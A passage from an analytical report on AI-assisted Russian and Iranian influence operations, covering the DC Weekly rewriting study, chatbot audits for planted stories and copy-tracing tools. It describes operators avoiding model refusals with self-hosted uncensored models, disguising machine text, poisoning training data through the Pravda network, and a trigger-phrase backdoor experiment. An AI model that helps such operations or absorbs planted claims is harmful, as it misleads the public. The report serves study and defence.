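Its subjects also changed. The researchers used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a group of words that tend to occur together. They fitted a model with 28 topics to each period and calculated the entropy of every article's mixture:

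H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article about a single topic has an entropy of 0, and entropy rises as the article divides more evenly among topics. Average entropy was 0.29 before the switch and 0.45 after it. It also rose after the switch with every other number of topics the researchers tried, from 4 to 48.

The study calls 0.45 "almost twice" 0.29, but it is about 55 per cent higher. If the study used natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.29 corresponds to an article that is about 92 per cent one topic and 8 per cent another, and 0.45 to one split about 83 to 17. A larger problem with using this measure to show that the site covered more subjects is that it describes how mixed the average article was. A newspaper with a hundred articles on a hundred different subjects would score 0 if each article covered only one. The wider range of sources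 is better evidence that the site's coverage had broadened.

In a second, more direct test of what the site wrote about, the researchers had a language model score how well statements such as "The text mentions guns" followed from each article from June and October 2023. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns, from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, and from 0.70 to 0.83 for international news. It fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for American domestic news. Guns and crime still scored higher in October after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, which suggests that Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October does not fully explain the increase.

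### The persuasion survey

More articles would be of little use if readers found them less convincing. Wack and colleagues tested this in a preregistered survey experiment, with the plan published in advance. They chose 10 articles at random from each period, all about Russia's invasion of Ukraine so that a change of subject would not distort the comparison. They analyzed responses from 880 American adults, after excluding eight who finished in under 90 seconds and four who failed an attention check.

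Participants read articles from one period or the other. They rated how much they agreed with an article's main argument and how credible they found the website, both on a five-point scale. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement over baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the rewritten ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings for the site differed between the two groups by 0.012 on a 0-to-1 scale (P = 0.513), and readers were no less willing to share the rewritten articles.

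A result that isn't significant does not prove that two things are equal. The published figures for credibility imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.05, so a large loss of credibility is unlikely, at least for these articles. But ten articles are a small sample of each period, and the study's margins of error account for differences between respondents, not between articles.

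People at RT, The Gateway Pundit and similar outlets wrote the earlier articles in the survey, so the results showed that a 2023 model could rewrite news without making it noticeably less convincing than partisan human writing. The survey did not test the fabricated stories that the site existed to publish, and its participants were paid to read articles they might never have opened otherwise.

### How much of the change was due to AI

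The study compares the site before and after 20 September, but the operators changed their sources at the same time as their use of AI, so the difference between the periods doesn't isolate AI's effect. The greater attention to guns and crime might simply reflect what Fox News chose to cover, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the shift in subjects may have been accidental.

DC Weekly's output slumped in the two months before the switch on 20 September, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase. The researchers therefore based their figure of 2.4 on the earlier, busier months. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which looks for a jump in weekly output at the switch, and found a significant one. But this method gives most weight to the weeks around the switch, so some of the jump may have been recovery from the slump.

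Nobody outside the operation knows why output fell. The operators may have cut back while they built the new system, in which case the drop was part of adopting AI. They may instead have run short of staff or money and then received more of both, which could have raised output even without AI. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out other internal changes. A war that began 17 days after the switch also gave every news site more to publish.

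Another reason to doubt that rewriting itself caused the increase is that it adds a step to copying and pasting, which is already about the easiest way to publish an article. Wack and colleagues suggest that the scoring saved time by helping the operators find articles. The operators may also have automated other parts of the work when they introduced the model. A similar site under the same management that had kept copying by hand would help separate these explanations, but the study has no such site.

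There is good evidence that AI let DC Weekly draw on new sources and disguise its copying without an obvious loss of credibility. The 2.4 figure comes from one site under one set of managers, and I would not use it to predict what AI does for others.

### Models that no company can switch off

DC Weekly's operators used a commercial model, so the company behind it could have closed their account. John Mark Dougan, who runs the CopyCop sites, has very likely moved to models on servers he controls. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain an "uncensored" version of Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. Uncensored versions are altered by third parties to refuse fewer requests.

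Recorded Future found evidence that Dougan runs his own models. In an interview with French television, he showed code that called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. In February 2025, a CopyCop site also published model output that gave a knowledge cutoff of January 2023. The company's analysts used that date and the popularity of various uncensored models to narrow the likely candidates to two small versions of Llama 3. The evidence that Dougan runs his own models is strong, but the exact version is closer to a guess, since the cutoff dates that models give can be wrong.

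Operators who host a model themselves avoid refusals and bans, and no AI company can read their prompts. The output may be worse, because removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions. CopyCop's software asked for articles in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. In one case, the model generated a request for the user to clarify the text and specify a structure, and the site published it.

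Refusals by commercial models have limited effect because operators can turn to other models. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. OpenAI found that about two weeks later the user asked the model to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mentioned the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, running on local machines. Operators can also spread their work among companies. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the people behind a Russian operation it had exposed in 2024 returned the following year and were making videos with other companies' tools.

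### What OpenAI has caught

When operators do use a commercial service, its owner can see drafts, instructions and internal reports that never appear in public. In the case of Manuel Godsin, the nonexistent analyst whose articles ran in South African newspapers, OpenAI investigated after a tip from Meta and banned an account, probably in Russia, that had been generating long articles about African politics, some of which were published under Godsin's name. The user sometimes pasted in edits and feedback in Russian, attributing them to a manager. Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library catalogue, and his portrait matched a picture of a law student in Saint Petersburg.

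An Iranian operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) calls "Bogus Bylines", worked in much the same way. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and draft their pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or midsize, though one had almost 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI could not identify the operators and thought they might be a commercial firm working for a client.

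The number of articles overstates how many editors the operators fooled. One of the seven invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, had a column in a small Florida newspaper (Mina, *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, 2026). He also appeared in Daily Kos, a progressive American site, but in a section where anyone can post without review. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the seven, according to NBC News reporting cited in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. AI seems to have helped this operation place its articles, whereas at DC Weekly it mostly supplied the background.

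The Russian operation in the same report depended much less on AI. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and only a minority of their work involved generating fakes, such as "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings. They ran a bogus research centre in Latin America whose local staff did real research, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. One deception they described to their superiors could have been carried out decades ago. They said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on Bandera's admirers.

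Some operators still copy articles instead of generating them with AI. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, reports that OpenAI's models had not written the institute's articles and that 34 of 36 in a sample were copies.

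These cases show what AI can do for an operation, but not how often operations use it. OpenAI sees only its own customers, catches only some of those who run operations, and decides which cases to publish. Operators also exaggerate in reports to their superiors, and the Russians took credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that may be innocent or part of an operation.

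### Lost wording and new traces

Software that looks for shared wording misses rewritten articles, just as phrase searches did at DC Weekly. Investigators now have to compare details that survive a rewrite, such as names, quotations, dates and pictures.

Pictures can be especially useful because operators often forget to rename the files. The two CopyCop sites that ran the same *Epoch Times* story in different words also used the same picture, and its filename contained the original headline. Recorded Future used such filenames to find the articles CopyCop had copied and to connect its new sites with its old ones.

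Leaked prompts are easier to notice, but they differ in what they prove. An instruction to favour one party reveals what the operators wanted. A remark about a knowledge cutoff shows only that a model wrote the text and nobody checked it, which could also happen at an honest but careless publisher. Leaks are also rare. Only a few of DC Weekly's articles contained them, so searching for them would have missed nearly all of its output, and a site without any may still be machine-written.

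Operators also learn from exposure. After Recorded Future's first report on CopyCop in May 2024, the network's new sites showed fewer signs of AI and no longer used the traffic-counting software that had helped link the old ones. Without that software, the operators lost detailed figures on their own readership. The 2025 leaks suggest that they soon became less careful again.

Other operators try to hide the style of machine-written text. The user behind the Godsin articles sometimes told ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and avoid em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, someone had deleted the dashes, which left a garbled sentence near the top.

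## How far planted stories travel

AI lets operators publish more stories, but they also want people to see those stories, trusted sources to repeat them and readers to change their beliefs. Most published figures measure only one of these outcomes and are easily mistaken for measures of another.

| Outcome | Usual evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Counts of sites, articles or stories | Whether anyone read them |
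| Exposure | Visits to a site, views of a post | Whether the viewers were people, and whether they paid attention |
| Repetition by a trusted source | A politician's speech, a newspaper article, a chatbot's answer | Whether someone paid for it, and whether the audience accepted it |
| Changed belief | Surveys and experiments | Whether people would have met the story in ordinary life |

The 15 million articles of the Pravda network, for instance, are evidence of publication alone.

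### Sites with few readers

Few people visit most of these sites. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* puts most Pravda pages at fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, though a caption gives the same number per day for a single site. Either figure is small for a network that publishes in dozens of languages.

Sites with machine-written articles have also struggled to find readers. In December 2023 Recorded Future examined Election Watch, a Doppelgänger site about American politics that appeared to be AI-generated. One of the company's analysts told CyberScoop that social media posts promoting the site's articles drew at most "a handful or so of views" (*Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience*). Meta saw little sign that real users of its platforms were spreading the articles. REST Media, an anonymous "analytical" portal that Storm-1516's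 distribution network had long promoted, closed in March 2026 and blamed "sustained and coordinated pressure". The newsletter gnidaproject, in *Disinformation update*, instead attributes the closure to low readership, saying that most of the portal's articles had not reached a thousand views.

Low traffic doesn't prove that a site has failed, however. DC Weekly existed to give people on X something to cite, so it could succeed with hardly any regular readers.

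### Views on social media

Some Storm-1516 stories have reached far more people on X than fake newspapers attract. Maitland, Lee and Roache (2025), in *New Kremlin-Linked Influence Campaign Targeting Moldovan Elections Draws 17 Million Views*, describe stories accusing Moldova's government of corruption that circulated before the September 2025 election. In February 2026, a bogus French website claimed that newly released emails tied President Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. NewsGuard counted 38,000 X posts about the claim, with 20.4 million views in total. The French foreign ministry published a rebuttal.

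Views are a weak measure of how many people saw a story. X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so one person who scrolls past five posts about Macron can add five views. The Macron posts averaged about 540 views each, and a few large accounts probably accounted for most of the total. One X account, Johnny Midnight, has more than 630,000 followers and has posted almost 60 of Storm-1516's stories, according to Meduza's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it, then reinstated it a week later without comment.

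The operation spreads some of its stories itself. DFRLab found that one account spreading the group's stories about Armenia had published over 373,000 posts in about three years, or more than 325 a day. Nearly 94 per cent of its posts in 2026 were reposts. Other accounts spread stories for money. SGDSN reports that the owner of AlphaFox78 admitted receiving $100 from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian activist living in Russia's consulate in Sydney, to post a video of Haitians supposedly voting illegally in the United States. Boikov had reportedly paid him about ten times.

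These payments make the more alarming assessments harder to verify. Recorded Future (2025) called CopyCop's impact "significant" because its targeted stories regularly drew high organic engagement, even though hardly anyone shared its machine-written filler. But engagement is organic only if the operators neither bought nor faked it, and outsiders can rarely establish that when the operators pay some of the influencers.

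### Stories that trusted sources repeated

Counts of Storm-1516's stories vary. The Clemson researchers had tracked at least 52 by October 2024, according to PolitiFact, and SGDSN analysed 77 operations up to March 2025. Bloomberg had identified more than 190 stories by April 2026, when the group was producing them at twice the previous year's rate. *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) gives NewsGuard's total in late 2025 as only 44 false claims. The totals cover different periods, and the researchers probably also differ on whether two similar videos count as one story.

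Nobody seems to have published a tally of how each story fared. Accounts of the group's success keep returning to the story about Zelensky's yachts, which Marjorie Taylor Greene shared and JD Vance alluded to. EPC, a Brussels think tank, notes that SGDSN found many of the narratives were highly visible online, but that prominent Western figures had amplified only "some". If the yacht story were the only one they amplified, the success rate would be about one in 190. The true rate could be higher, because nobody has searched every politician's speeches and posts. The number of attempts may also be undercounted, because researchers often find stories through the accounts that spread them and may miss those that failed at once. Leaving out these failures makes the group look more successful than it is.

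Repetition by a news outlet also needs checking, because the operators often pay for it, and a paid article reflects their budget more than the story's appeal. SGDSN confirmed that in at least half of the 77 operations, the operators had placed articles in foreign media, mostly in Africa and the Middle East. At least seven times, the outlet labelled the article as sponsored or promoted content, or ran it in a section for such material. *The South African* acknowledged that an intermediary had paid it about €620 for a story claiming that Germany would admit 1.9 million Kenyan workers.

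People who aren't paid to spread planted stories can also repeat them in less visible places than a senator's interview. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia's source lists and in Community Notes, the corrections that X's users attach to misleading posts. Many readers would trust Wikipedia or a Community Note more than an unfamiliar news site.

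There is very little evidence on whether planted stories change beliefs. The DC Weekly survey can't show how scrolling past a headline affects someone. Election results don't settle the question either. Storm-1516 aimed several dozen fakes at Hungary before Viktor Orbán, the EU leader friendliest to Moscow, lost power in April 2026. It aimed more than 25 at Armenia, where Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, a frequent target, won decisively in June. The fakes evidently did not decide those elections in Moscow's favour, but nobody knows what the margins would have been without them. EPC suggests that the aim is "not so much to convince as to confuse". If so, a survey that asked whether people believed the yacht story would not measure the intended effect.

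### Why operators' success reports are unreliable

Leaked internal documents may exaggerate how far planted stories travel. The operators can see their own traffic figures, but they report to the officials who fund them. Files from the Agency for Social Design, the contractor behind Doppelgänger, include chats in which a Kremlin official discusses funding and approvals. In the Bloomberg investigation *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) compare the agency to a Western consulting firm, with performance targets and case studies.

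Lyndell reports that the agency's press folder held attempts to debunk the yacht story alongside reposts of it, so the agency could use a fact-checker's rebuttal as proof that its work had been noticed. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, add that Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their influence to confuse researchers as well as to justify their budgets. They mention Operation Overload, which flooded analysts with requests to debunk its fakes.

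The documents are still good evidence of what the operators planned and whom they paid, where investigators can check those details against other records. Claims of influence are harder to check, and outside assessors may have their own interests. NewsGuard and Recorded Future, for example, sell monitoring services, which are easier to sell when the threat seems large. Their counts of views and sites deserve more weight than their descriptions of how serious the threat is.

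### Data voids, retrieval and training data

Search engines and chatbots can bring a story from a site with no readers to a large audience. This is most likely when a question falls into a data void, meaning that reliable sources do not cover it. An invented event starts out in a void because honest reporters have not written about it. Someone who asks about it finds mainly the sites that carry the story, at least until fact-checkers respond. Layering makes this worse. As Lawfare explains, once fringe sites have repeated a story's particular terms often enough, AI systems that collect and summarise web pages can reinforce it.

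Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they search the web before they answer. The system turns the user's question into a search query, fetches some of the pages it finds, and passes their text to the language model, which writes an answer from it. A planted article can affect an answer as soon as the search tool finds it, and the company running the chatbot can remove it from the search results by blocking the site.

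Planted stories can also reach a model through training, which is slower than search and harder to undo. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and adjust the model's internal numbers, or weights, until it predicts that text well. A planted article that influences the weights can affect answers long afterwards, even when the model runs no search and gives users no link to inspect. Blocking the site then makes no difference, and the surest remedy is to retrain the model on cleaner text, which is very expensive.

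Writers use "LLM grooming" for attempts to exploit either route, so claims about it are hard to assess. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites a warning by the research group American Sunlight Project that the Pravda network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than people. The sites' low traffic fits that theory, and John Mark Dougan, who runs CopyCop, has spoken in Moscow about influencing how future AI is trained. But cheap automated copying would look much the same without any plan to influence chatbots.

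The best evidence on whether planted stories reach AI training data comes from DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), which searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers draw training text. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 one year later. The later figure is equal to only 0.002 per cent of even one monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages, though the share would be much larger among pages on a subject that few other sites cover.

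A model doesn't necessarily learn the text of every archived page. To test this, the researchers gave the opening sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and checked whether it continued the article word for word. It reproduced almost all of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It did not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a Doppelgänger site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Common Crawl stored pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, without their text, because the pages load it with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run.

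DFRLab concludes that Russian propaganda has "already" compromised training data. The RT result supports this for one widely copied article from a declared state broadcaster. The experiment was not a proper test of the Pravda network, because the model's training text ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles were published. Also, a model's ability to recite an article from its first sentence does not show that it would assert the article's claims when a user asks about laboratories.

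DFRLab also cites an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model with 13 billion parameters. Those documents trained the model to produce gibberish in response to a particular trigger phrase. It may be much harder to change a model's answers about a war that thousands of accurate articles have covered.

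### The "Project 2026" plans

Baker and Bengani describe 73 leaked files, dating from May 2023 to April 2026, which show that Russian contractors want to influence chatbots. The files set out a scheme called Project 2026 to build imitation encyclopedias, media outlets and think tanks that would supply content to search engines and language models.

One proposal, dated 14 April 2026, called for an Armenian copy of Wikipedia. Editors would track which pages drew the most readers and add their own material to them, including invented crimes by a leading politician. The planners expected 5,000 visitors a day within three months. A German project, by its own account, already had 200,000 web pages. It aimed to edit 100 articles a month for search engines and use them to "train" six AI platforms a month. Like CopyCop's filler, the thousands of accurate pages in a copied encyclopedia help hide the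 few false ones.

Most of the files lack the agency's logo, but there is good reason to think they are genuine. European officials and researchers recognised the style from earlier leaks. Bloomberg also used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in screenshots of the operation's publishing system had existed. It found that almost all of them had shared one address on a server in Russia.

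There is much less evidence that the plan worked. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, which their hosting company had recently suspended. The sites dated from January, three months before the date on the proposal, so they may belong to an earlier stage or to a different project. The German document doesn't name its sites, so outsiders can't check the 200,000 pages. The target of "training" six platforms a month also sounds like it was written for a manager, because an outside contractor can't train another company's model. The contractor can only publish text and hope that the company's software collects it.

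### What the chatbot audits counted

Researchers have tested whether chatbots repeat planted stories, and the main rates they report range from 5 per cent to about 70 per cent. Much of the difference comes from the questions they asked and what they counted as repetition.

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5 per cent of answers, debunked it in 48.2 per cent and gave an inconclusive reply in 18.2 per cent. Four of the chatbots stated as fact that fighters from Ukraine's Azov unit had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, a claim that came from a staged Storm-1516 video.

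On 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok to test whether grooming was the right explanation. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, and three concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five concerned details that only pro-Kremlin sites had covered, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They asked each chatbot every question four times in each of two cities, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site.

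None of the 96 answers to the well-known questions cited Pravda, while about 11 per cent of the 320 answers to the narrower ones did. The researchers infer that data voids, rather than grooming, explain the citations. If Pravda had reshaped what the models learned in training, it would probably have affected answers to the well-known questions too, so the result is evidence against grooming through training. It is weaker evidence against grooming through retrieval. The researchers argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. But copying everything also fills the voids, intentionally or not.

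By their count, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited a Pravda site. Citations are therefore a poor guide to which chatbot misleads its users.

Riddle, an outlet that publishes analysis of Russia, argues that these findings don't contradict NewsGuard's, because obscure topics drive the repetition in both. That explains only part of the difference. Even if all 21 supporting answers had been replies to NewsGuard's five questions, the rate for those questions would be 13 per cent, far below NewsGuard's 33.5. The remaining gap could come from the six or more other chatbots that NewsGuard tested, its ten other stories, or the wording of its prompts, which Alyukov and colleagues say was designed to evade safety filters. NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts, so outsiders can't separate these causes. The critics also accuse NewsGuard of confusing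 claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged, but this is hard to square with its separate figure for debunked answers.

Voids also close over time. UTS (2025) reports that in November 2025 an author at the University of Technology Sydney retried two of NewsGuard's questions, including the one about the effigy. ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. The test was informal, but it fits the idea that chatbots are most likely to repeat a planted story while it is new.

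The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, asked four chatbots about broader subjects, such as peace talks and refugees. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes their 300 answers in five languages. About 18 per cent of the answers cited a source tied to the Russian state, and only two links led to Pravda sites. The share rose from 11 per cent for neutral questions to 24 per cent for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. The audit counted all such citations, including any that the chatbot accompanied with a warning.

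By contrast, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that rates news sites, chose topics because they were data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) collected 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 per cent of its answers and Mistral in 71 per cent.

GDI counts very different answers as repeating a claim. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral simply answered yes in one of its eight attempts. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers in which it repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48 per cent, or about 20 and 34 per cent of all their answers. If GDI asked every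 question eight times, as it did this one, each model's 128 answers cover only 16 questions.

| Audit | Choice of questions | What the headline figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, via The Decoder | 15 false stories that Pravda sites had spread | Answers that repeated the story | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 3 well-known claims, 10 narrower ones | Answers that supported the claim | 5% |
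| Maristany de las Casas | 5 broad topics, in neutral and slanted wording | Answers that cited a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers that repeated the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |

None of these figures estimates how often an ordinary user meets a planted story. That depends on how many real questions fall into data voids. If v is that share, and chatbots present a false claim as true in a share a of the answers to such questions and a share b of all others, the overall rate is

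va + (1 − v)b

GDI in effect set v, the share of questions that fall into a void, to 1. Based on its result for Claude, a would be about 0.20. If only one question in a thousand fell into a void, voids would add 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. The real v is unknown outside the AI companies, so Alyukov and colleagues ask them to release aggregate data on users' questions.

The choice of model also matters. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models on 14 propaganda narratives, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest while Mistral's ranked in the bottom third, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. This agrees with GDI's comparison, although the Estonian test was graded by a Claude model, which disinformation specialists had validated first. Results also go out of date quickly. Euronews (2026) reports that when a July 2026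 study found chatbots citing an outlet under EU sanctions, OpenAI objected that the model tested had been retired and was available only through its developer interface.

DFRLab and GDI both recommend blocking known propaganda sites at the retrieval stage. GDI tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the blocklist, and for only one with it. But Claude agreed with the false claim about as often either way, in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. A blocklist also can't stop copies on unlisted sites. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, ChatGPT cited the same RT article, found on a little-known Azerbaijani website, when answering questions in Italian, Spanish and German.

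## Tracing copied text, machine writing and site ownership

A blocklist covers only sites that somebody has already found. To find more, researchers usually take an article whose source they know and search the web for copies. Schafer and colleagues did this with RT in 2024, using their free tool, the Information Laundromat. A copy shows where a site's text came from. To learn who runs the site, investigators need other evidence, such as registration records, advertising codes and publication times. They can also test whether a language model wrote the text, although this reveals much less about an influence operation than people often assume.

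### How a program scores a copy

Search engines return many pages that merely share a subject with the original, so the tool has to score how alike two texts are. It uses gestalt string matching, which compares characters and ignores meaning. The program finds the longest run of characters that appears in both texts. It then searches again in whatever lies to the left of that run, and in whatever lies to the right, until nothing more matches. If M is the number of matched characters and T is the number of characters in both texts together, then

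score = 2M / T

Identical texts score 100 per cent, and texts with no characters in common score 0.

In January 2023 RT ran the headline "Snowden Identifies 'real scandal' regarding Biden docs". If an editor changes "regarding" to "over", the longest run the two versions share is the first 34 characters, up to and including the space after "scandal'". To the right of that run, the program matches the 11 characters of " Biden docs" and then an "r" that "regarding" and "over" share, for a total of 46. The original has 54 characters and the edited version 49, so the score is (2 × 46)/(54 + 49), or 89 per cent.

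| Version of the headline | Matched characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Snowden identifies 'real scandal' over Biden docs | 46 | 89% |
| Snowden reveals 'actual scandal' round Biden docs | 38 | 74% |
| Biden files hide a worse outrage, says Snowden | 7 | 14% |

Capitalization doesn't affect these scores. Schafer and colleagues found the second version on a fake local news site for Little Rock, Arkansas, where software had apparently replaced words with synonyms. In the article itself, "classified materials" had become "delicate supplies". The third version is an invented example of what a language model might write, and it matches only on "Snowden". "Biden" also appears in both headlines, but because "Snowden" opens one headline and closes the other, the program has nothing left to compare after matching it.

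Investigators who suspect a rewrite can compare names and numbers, which tend to survive rewording better than quotations. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested 11 commercial "humanizers", tools that reword AI text so that detectors will classify it as human. Each tool changed or dropped between 2 and 13 of 56 numbers and up to 8 of 23 names, but altered at least 11 of 15 passages in quotation marks. Most of those passages were sample phrases or similar text, but the pattern also held for US government texts in which most of the quotations were statements by named people. On those texts, a downloadable humanizer kept at least 97 per cent of names and numbers but reworded at least two-thirds of the quotations, despite instructions to leave quotations unchanged. A mismatched quotation is therefore weak evidence against copying.

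### The search for copies of RT

Schafer and colleagues started with 1,547 English-language articles that RT published in 2023, made up of all 490 opinion pieces and 1,057 other articles with "Zelensky" or "NATO" in the headline. Opinion pieces suited the method because they tend to be longer and more distinctive than news reports. They also carry bylines, which RT's news articles rarely do, and a byline that survives on another site is good evidence of copying.

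The tool ran each article through four search engines, a news database and a plagiarism checker, with searches set to the United States and to Belgium. This produced more than 60,000 links on 3,600 domains. To remove chance resemblances, the researchers averaged the scores for each domain and required more links from domains with lower averages.

| Domain's average score | Links needed to keep the domain |
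|---|---|
| Below 60% | Dropped, however many links it had |
| 60% to under 70% | 3 |
| 70% to under 80% | 2 |
| 80% or more | 1 |

These rules left 391 domains. The researchers then removed five by hand, all of which had matched one short RT item about Finland joining NATO. They estimated that a more thorough check would remove at most about 20 of the remaining 386, which would mean the final list had a precision of about 95 per cent or better. However, they had individually confirmed only some of the sites.

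The tool's recall is unknown because there is no full list of sites that copy RT. The researchers believe they missed more sites than they wrongly included. The tool collected only the first 40 results from each search engine and was unlikely to find translated or substantially rewritten articles. When it compared whole web pages, sidebars and other unrelated text also lowered the score of an exact copy.

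Averaging scores also left some sites off the list. The researchers confirmed by hand that Zero Hedge, a financial blog, had republished RT articles, but its average score was too low for inclusion. X also fell below the cut-off, probably because people who post RT's articles there add their own comments.

The researchers' organisation, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, later changed the rules for a daily dashboard of RT copies. According to its *Guarding the US Election Against Russian Information Laundering*, a domain with at least ten matches qualified whatever its average score, while a domain with only one match needed a score above 90 per cent. Every match also had to exceed 60 per cent. A site that copied RT often was no longer excluded for a low average, but a site whose only match scored 85 per cent, which the original study would have kept, no longer qualified.

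### Correct matches and wrong accusations

At least 88 of the domains that Schafer and colleagues found were aggregators, which collect articles from many outlets. One was Ground News, whose stated purpose is to show readers a range of sources. It had 133 links and an average score above 90 per cent. Archive.li, which stores copies of web pages, scored almost as high. The San Francisco Telegraph, a fake local paper that ran RT's articles under its own byline, appeared only four times.

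The score measures how much of the text matches, so it can't distinguish an aggregator that credits its sources from a site that hides them. Someone has to check the page for a credit, and even a credit may not settle the question. Azerbaycan24, one of the most frequent copiers, often credited RT at the very end of an article, where few readers would notice.

A match also doesn't show how the text reached a site. Some of the RT articles on the website of David Icke, a British conspiracy theorist, had come from InfoWars, which had taken them from RT. The RT study started from RT's own pages, so its researchers could be confident about the original source. When an investigator starts with an article of unknown origin, two sites with the same text may both have copied a third. According to the tool's notice, quoted in GIJN's *Look Inside the Open Source ‘Information Laundromat’ Tool for Examining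 Website Content*, its results are not evidence "of where that text originated". Peter Benzoni, who developed the tool, told GIJN that he intended it to generate leads rather than automate an investigation.

The strangest matches came from abandoned web addresses that someone had revived. One had belonged to a shop for formal dresses, and another, buypainpills.net, had apparently sold prescription painkillers. Both now had pages identical to RT's, along with a home page in Chinese that seemed to offer an online lottery. Visitors could not navigate between the home page and the RT copies. The researchers thought the sites might be part of a scheme to manipulate search rankings, but could not establish why anyone had put RT's articles there.

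### Clues to a shared owner

Another site that looked exactly like RT, swentr.site, was much easier to explain. RT's parent company had registered the address on 5 March 2022, three days after the European Union banned the broadcaster.

Registration records are rarely this helpful now. Indicator, a publication that trains online investigators, notes that privacy services and data protection laws hide many owners' names. Investigators therefore look for technical details that several sites share, but these are also getting harder to find. Many sites use standard templates with few distinctive features, and Google has changed how it handles the codes that once linked sites to the same account.

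The Information Laundromat's *About the Indicator Tier System and Interpreting Results* sorts the remaining clues into three tiers. The clues include IP addresses, which are numbers that identify servers on the internet, and security certificates, which are files that prove a site's identity to a browser. One certificate can cover many sites. The clues also include analytics and advertising codes, which let an owner count visitors and measure whether advertisements work.

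| Tier | Examples | Innocent explanations for a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "conclusive" | Ownership verification codes, analytics and advertising codes, registration details, certificates, IP addresses | A marketing agency uses one code for several clients; a hosting company puts many customers on one address |
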